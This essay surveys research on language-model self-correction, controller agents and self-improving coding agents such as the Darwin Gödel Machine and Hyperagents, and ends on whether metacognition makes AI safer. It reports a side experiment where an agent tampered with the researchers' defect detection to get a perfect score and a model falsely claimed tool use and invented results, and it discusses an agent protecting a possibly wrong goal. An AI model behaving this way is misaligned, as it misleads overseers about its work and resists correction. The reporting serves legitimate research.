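To correct an answer, a system has to find the error and then repair it, and it can fail at either step. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews its work. It flags 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. It corrects five of the wrong answers but changes six of the right ones to wrong ones, so it ends up with 79 correct answers. If an outside test had stopped it from changing the right answers, it would have reached 85.

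In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

A model might leave an error alone because it cannot recognise it, or because it never checks. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but let the same statement stand in its own reply. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot*:

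blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most answers in the usual collections of examples contain no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while answers written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. But every reply in this test contained an error, and in ordinary use a model that reconsiders must also avoid making correct answers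 wrong.

The results were much weaker for models' own errors. When Tsui presented these as a user's errors, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that models review their work in a new session, so that it looks like someone else's. Tsui's figures suggest that this change alone would catch at most about one in nine of the errors a model had missed.

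### Reasoning about what to do next

On a long task, an agent also has to decide which earlier results to trust and build on, and when to stop. Suppose it has a promising proof that depends on one unchecked step. It could try to prove the step, have the rest checked first, or start again with a different approach.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave these decisions to a separate controller, which assigns work to other model calls or coding agents called workers. The controller repeats four stages:

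1. It updates a short account of what the work has established so far.
2. It lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget remains.
3. It weighs these options against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results they need, or stops and submits a stored result.

The researchers compared this four-stage controller with a direct controller that chose each action in a single call. Both had the same kinds of workers and the same limit on model calls. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct software, the four-stage controller passed 71.5% of tests with GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for the coding agent Codex. With Opus 4.8 it scored 67.2%, slightly more than Claude Code's 65.5%. On three other benchmarks, covering proofs, abstract puzzles and long reasoning problems, the average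 gain over direct control was 3.6 to 4.2 points.

The comparison tests the whole design, so it doesn't show whether the stages, the short account or the stored results helped most. The controller's calls also count towards the limit, so the extra deliberation could lower the score when the limit is low.

Dahal and colleagues also checked whether a correct answer had appeared at any point in a run. An agent may fail because it never finds a correct proof, or because it finds one and then submits a flawed revision. In most settings, their controller found a correct answer more often than direct control did, but it was not always better at selecting that answer.

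### Rewriting code with and without proof

The responses so far leave the system largely unchanged. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is an improvement. The proof depends on the machine's axioms, so a false axiom could still justify a harmful change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that most changes to a real AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. For example, a new testing tool may seem useful to a coding agent but confuse it on some tasks.

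Their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model. The model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the rest of the program, including its tools and instructions. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
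3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system records its score.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance that the system picks a particular parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the agent's score and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that scores 50% and already has nine offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% and has none. The search can therefore return to a weak agent whose design may lead somewhere better. In the main run, the lineage of the best agent included two drops in score.

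After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes included a tool that replaces a piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, agents improved with one model gained little when run with others, for example rising from 35.6% to 36.8%.

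### What the diagnosis contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The scores come from subsets of the two benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, so each round edits the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Each round edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
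| Full method | 50% | 38% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version in which the starting agent made all the changes gained 19, so most of the gain did not require agents to get better at modifying agents. The archive mattered more than letting improved agents make the changes, since the version without it gained only three points. All the versions used outside scores to identify the best agent and, where there was an archive, to guide the choice of parents.

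None of these versions left out the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show how much reading the failure logs helped. Random changes and outside scoring might also produce some improvement, just as damaged robots can find a new gait without working out what is broken. The agents also did not fully diagnose themselves, because OpenAI's o1, a different model from the one that powered them, made the diagnosis and had access to the hidden tests that the agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the agents had memorised the answers to those tests, and see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

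In a side experiment, researchers asked the system to fix a specific defect. When its input was very long, the underlying model sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool and invented the result. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes, but it had interfered with the researchers' method of detecting the defect, which remained. Such interference occurred even though the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and it was more frequent when they left the code visible.

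An outside score therefore doesn't protect against this if the agent can change what the score depends on. The system had diagnosed the defect correctly, but the score rewarded any change that made the defect undetectable.

### Improving the way a system improves

Later systems changed other parts of this method. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the results of all of an agent's descendants, because a mediocre agent may produce excellent successors. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task.

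The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure for proposing changes. It also relied on modifying an agent being a programming task, so an agent that got better at programming should also get better at improving itself. An agent that got better at writing poems would not gain this advantage. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents in one editable program. A *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* modifies the whole program, including itself.

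Besides programming, the tests covered predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function that trains a simulated robot. Each figure is the median of five runs on new test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Original, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
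| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates how much Hyperagents improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but Hyperagents did not need anyone to redesign the procedure for each task.

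The best evidence that the meta agents had learned something general comes from moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With a meta agent from the earlier runs, 50 rounds raised the score from 0 to 0.62. Moving only the task agent gave 0.10, and starting from scratch gave 0. Here too, the original agent failed because of the answer format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. After 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience therefore seems to have saved time, but it did not clearly improve the final result.

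Some meta agents had built a record of scores and a memory for explanations of past results. One recorded that an earlier version judged papers too harshly, a later one was more balanced, and the next change had gone too far, with the agent now accepting 94% of papers. It then wrote stricter rules for rejection. This is self-diagnosis in a fairly full sense, since the program recorded an error, proposed a cause and changed itself. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the memory separately, and in the main experiments the agents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents.

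### Fixed or learned metacognition

*Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that agents need to learn how to manage their own learning to keep improving across many kinds of task. It calls a procedure that people design and fix *extrinsic* metacognition, and one that the agent controls and adapts *intrinsic*. An extrinsic procedure may not suit a new task. For example, a method that trains on correct answers can't be used when nobody can check the answers. The agent may also outgrow the procedure, for example by producing solutions too difficult for its checking method to judge.

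Liu and van der Schaar give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It did better when it chose its own goals than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts, although its method of learning new skills stayed the same. They acknowledge that a few cases like this do not establish their claim. The hyperagent results support the part of the claim about new tasks, since the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine failed outside programming, but they don't show that a learned procedure is better than one that people have adapted to the task.

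Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent with full control over its learning could get stuck learning unproductively or drift away from what people want. They suggest dividing the work, for instance by letting people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. People could then give it more control as it proves reliable.

### Would better metacognition make AI safer?

Part of the case for building metacognition into language models is safety. A model that checked its reasoning more carefully would make fewer plausible-sounding mistakes and be less likely to agree with whatever its user believes. Researchers who rely on such models to study AI safety would be less likely to accept a bad argument. A model could also help them distinguish real disagreements among experts from cases where the experts have simply read different papers.

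Better metacognition might also make a model behave more consistently. Suppose a coding agent is about to cheat on a test of its program. If it stopped to compare this plan with the rest of its training and instructions, it might recognise that cheating conflicts with most of them. An agent with long-term memory could make a similar check before storing a new goal.

The obvious objection is that these skills would make AI more capable in general, and so bring forward the dangerous systems that the safety work is meant to prepare for. Supporters of the argument accept this, but reply that developers have commercial reasons to build in metacognition anyway, and that improving it ahead of other abilities would probably do more good than harm. They can't show that it would, and even a small acceleration could be disastrous if it left too little time to make such systems safe.

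The benefit also depends on the agent's goals already being mostly good. Everitt and Hutter's self-corruption aware agent had a reason to protect its goal even if its designers had chosen the wrong one. An agent that checks every action against a bad goal would likewise pursue that goal more consistently, and might stop making the slips that would have revealed it.
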